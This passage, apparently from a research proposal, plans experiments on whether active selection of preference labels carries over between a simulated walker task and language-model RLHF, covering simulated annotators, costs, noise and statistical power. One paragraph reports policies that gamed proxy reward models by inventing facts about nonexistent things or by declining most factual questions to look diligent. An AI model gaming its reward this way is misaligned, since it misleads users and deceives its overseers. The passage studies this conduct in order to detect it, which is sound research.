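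The curve describes labels on pairs chosen without knowledge of their quality, so it doesn't limit what active selection could do. Suppose labels are error-free and there is only one prompt. Comparing every pair among 200 responses takes 19,900 labels, and the winner is on average about 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical response. A knockout tournament, in which each comparison depends on earlier results, finds the best of 20,000 responses with 19,999 labels, and that response is on average about 4.0 standard deviations better than a typical one. Real labels are noisy and have to serve many prompts, so a gain this large is unlikely. The paper lists human labels, policy training and adaptive collection of preferences as future work.

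### Simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate people's inconsistency as well as their preferences. They made 13 simulated annotators by prompting several commercial language models in different ways, and for training they reversed 25% of the answers at random. A thousand training labels cost $6. Without the random reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person.

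The noise affected how the methods ranked. Picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO with consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, but PPO did better with human labels, at 55% against 51%. The noisy annotators also reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human labels, while the single GPT-4 prompt did not.

AlpacaFarm is the best evidence that a simulator can rank methods as people would. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results, but that figure includes systems they did not train, such as GPT-4. For the six methods they trained in both the simulated and human settings, the correlation is 0.94. Two of those six used no preference labels, and none chose which pairs to label, so nobody has validated AlpacaFarm for comparing selection rules.

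The simulator is a poor guide to a model's quality. A PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from, while PPO with human labels won 55%. Such a simulator could be used more safely to test whether two domains rank methods alike than to test how many labels a method saves.

Current studies have replaced the 13 annotators with stronger single models, such as the GPT-5 models that Oh and colleagues used and the Gemini-based simulator of Asghari and colleagues. *DxHF* (2025) simulates annotators that score two texts with a language model and then choose between them with an adjustable consistency $\beta$, much like the scripted teachers in B-Pref. Experiments can therefore use the same setting to control noise in both text and control tasks.

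### What people would cost

Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers a median of $21 an hour, and 10,000 human labels cost $3,000. That is $0.30 per label, or about 51 seconds of work. A label would cost $1.75 at the same wage if it took five minutes, as Gleave and Irving assumed for summaries.

The larger difficulty is that labels from one online run can't be reused in another. Each run trains a different policy, which generates different responses, so people have to label every run separately. With a fixed pool, people can label everything once, and researchers can then test any number of selection rules and seeds on the stored labels. This is probably why the experiments with human labels used fixed pools.

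It therefore makes sense to run most of the experiments with a simulated labeller first, and then use human labellers only for a final check on one or two rules.

### Six methods and three factors

The core comparison needs methods for choosing which pairs to label that make sense in both domains. Six reasonable choices are random selection, predicted preferences nearest 50%, ensemble disagreement, disagreement plus diversity, the largest reward gap, and double Thompson sampling. Researchers would run all six on a walker control task and on a language model with a gold reward model, using the same ensemble design in both.

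Random selection has to run inside the same online loop as the other five, with the same number of candidate responses and the same policy update. Every arm could train its policy on randomly chosen pairs scored by the reward model, and use its selection rule only to decide which pairs the labeller sees. This would keep contrasting pairs from helping the policy directly, as they could in Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

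Five of the previous explanations for conflicting results suggest what else to vary. A weak baseline and overly similar ensemble members are dealt with by the choices above, which leaves three factors:

| Factor | Walker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random policy, or one that already walks | Early or late checkpoint of the same model |
| Candidates | Stored clips, or clips from the current policy | Stored responses, or responses from the current policy |
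| Label noise | None, or Bradley-Terry noise | None, or Bradley-Terry noise |

Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations. Running all eight gives four comparisons for each factor in which only that factor changes. It also shows whether one factor's effect depends on another, for instance whether noise hurts selection only when the candidates are stored.

The noise has to be equally strong in both domains. A simple way to check this is to label the same pairs twice and adjust $\beta$ until the share of matching labels is the same in both. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, noise changed 33.6% of the labels. Two such labels on the same pair would match between 55 and 66% of the time, depending on how the noise is spread over easy and hard pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so that noise level is somewhat too high to represent them.

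Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, on prompts not used in the final test. Tuning has to be separate for each domain, because settings carried over from control could make a good method fail on text, as Alfano and colleagues' best schedule for the ant did.

Each label budget should be double the previous one because the curve is so flat. Budgets of 100 to 1,600 labels would cover most of the walker's learning. For text, budgets of 2,000 to 32,000 would start near the point where Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn. A run with the largest budget passes through the smaller ones, so testing all five takes little more work than testing one.

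Each arm should stop training where its score on validation prompts peaks, and the verdicts used for validation should count toward its label total. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* implies that the KL divergence from the starting model should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. If all arms stopped at the same divergence, an arm with more informative labels might stop too soon.

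### A judge that did not supply the labels

Lambert and Calandra argue that researchers who study one part of RLHF should keep the evaluation fixed, because otherwise the effects of different parts get mixed together. Even a fixed judge can be a bad one if it also supplied the labels, as the gold model did.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that policies can behave strangely when they learn a reward model's biases. They trained three families of models against equally accurate proxy reward models and scored the results with two gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold scores. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and in at least 97% of probes, policies trained on it invented facts about things that do not exist. The other rewarded the appearance of diligence, and its policies avoided answering between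 67% and 98% of factual questions. Policies related to their reward model also gained a fixed bonus of about 0.1 standard deviations.

The judge should come from a different model family than the labeller, the reward model and the policy. Experiments should also report the labeller's own verdict, which corresponds to the walker's true reward. If a rule improves results according to the labeller but not the independent judge, it has saved labels in learning the labeller's quirks. Checking response length, counting empty answers and asking a few questions about invented things would catch the worst failures with little extra work.

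### How many prompts and seeds

Suppose two methods have true win rates of 50% and 52% against the starting model. To detect the difference with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.52 \times 0.48\big]}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

independent prompts. AlpacaFarm's 805 test prompts can reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points, and Asghari and colleagues' 1,000 would detect about 6 if each verdict were a plain win or loss.

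A test of transfer may need to detect differences smaller than two points. In Muldrew and colleagues' summarisation runs, doubling the number of randomly sampled labels from 256 to 512 raised the win rate by only one point, so a rule that saved half the labels there would have had an advantage of about one point. Detecting a difference that small takes about 39,000 prompts per arm.

Asghari and colleagues average the judge's preference probabilities instead of counting wins, which reduces the number of prompts needed. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, 3,500 prompts are enough to detect a two-point difference. Testing all methods on the same prompts also helps, because some prompts are easy for every method.

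More prompts do nothing about the differences between training runs. Oh and colleagues report 54 standard deviations of the win rate, each from three seeds, and the median is 2.7 points. With that spread, detecting a two-point difference takes

$$\frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 2.7^2}{2^2} \approx 29$$

seeds per arm, even with unlimited prompts. Their largest standard deviation was 38.7 points, in a setting where some runs appear to have collapsed. The same formula then asks for almost 6,000 seeds. Collapses are better counted separately than averaged into a win rate.

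Testing whether a factor changes a rule's advantage requires comparing two differences, which doubles the number of runs to about 58 per method at each level of the factor. Each level covers four of the eight combinations, so 15 seeds per combination would be enough.

### How many methods a ranking needs

Spearman's rank correlation between the two domains is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

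where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. Swapping two neighbours adds 2 to the sum. With six methods, two separate swaps give $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.89$. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 are at least this close to a perfect match, which is 1.7%, or 3.3% in a two-sided test. The next lower value, 0.83, has a two-sided probability of 5.8%. Six methods must therefore reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

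That leaves little room for measurement error. Suppose the true win rates of the six methods have a standard deviation of 2 points and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. Then only $4/(4+1) = 80\%$ of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between the methods. Even if the true order were identical in both domains, the expected correlation would be about 0.8, and the experiment would usually fail to show that the ranking transfers. Halving the standard error raises the expected correlation to about 0.94.

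Adding methods also lowers the threshold for passing the test, from 0.79 with seven methods to 0.74 with eight and 0.65 with ten. D-optimal design and random selection with pseudo-labels would be good additions, although the second is not a selection rule.

With eight methods, eight combinations and 15 seeds, each domain needs 960 runs. At 32,000 labels per run, the language experiments would use about 31 million labels, which would cost about $184,000 at AlpacaFarm's 2023 price for simulated labels and $9.2 million at its price for human labels. The obvious choice is therefore to run a gold reward model on the researchers' own computers. A group with less computing power could test only random selection and ensemble disagreement in all eight combinations, and compare the other six methods in just one.

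A low correlation between domains is hard to interpret without knowing how well rankings agree within each domain. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), three separate groups of people carried out the same 165 tasks, and the agreement between people served as a ceiling for simulated users. A similar ceiling here would come from measuring how well the methods' rankings agree between two control tasks and between two language tasks. B-Pref's results varied with the task, so the rankings may differ even between Walker and Quadruped.

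### Results for and against each kind of transfer

The same experiment would test whether the benefit of a technique, the ranking of methods and the size of the saving carry over.

| Claim | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The same rule beats random selection in both domains | The rule saves labels on the walker, and the interval for text rules out a saving above 20% |
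| Ranking | A correlation of at least 0.74 among eight methods | A low correlation between domains, although tasks within each domain agree |
| Size | The interval for the difference between the two savings stays within 20 percentage points | That interval lies wholly outside 20 points |

The 20% limits are judgement calls, and researchers should set them before seeing any results. A lack of statistical significance alone does not place a result in either column.

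The size of the saving is the hardest of the three to establish because the win rate rises slowly with the number of labels. If it rises by 20 points between 2,000 and 32,000 labels, a one-point error in the win rate at 16,000 changes the estimated number of labels by about 15%.

The three factors would help explain a failure to transfer. If disagreement-based selection saves labels for a walker that starts from scratch but not for one that can already walk, pretraining is a likely cause. If it helps the language model with fresh responses but not with stored ones, under the same labeller, the candidate responses are responsible. If it works in both domains without label noise but fails in both with it, much of the control literature's results depend on scripted teachers that never make mistakes.

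The last experiment would use human labelers to compare random selection with the best selection rule on a language model. Detecting a two-point difference would take 29 seeds in each of two arms. At 8,000 labels per run, that is 464,000 labels, which would cost about $139,000 at AlpacaFarm's price, or $812,000 if each comparison takes five minutes. Five seeds per arm would cost $24,000 at AlpacaFarm's price but could detect only a difference of about five points or more. A group with that budget should run the experiment only if the simulated experiments have already found an advantage of at least five points.
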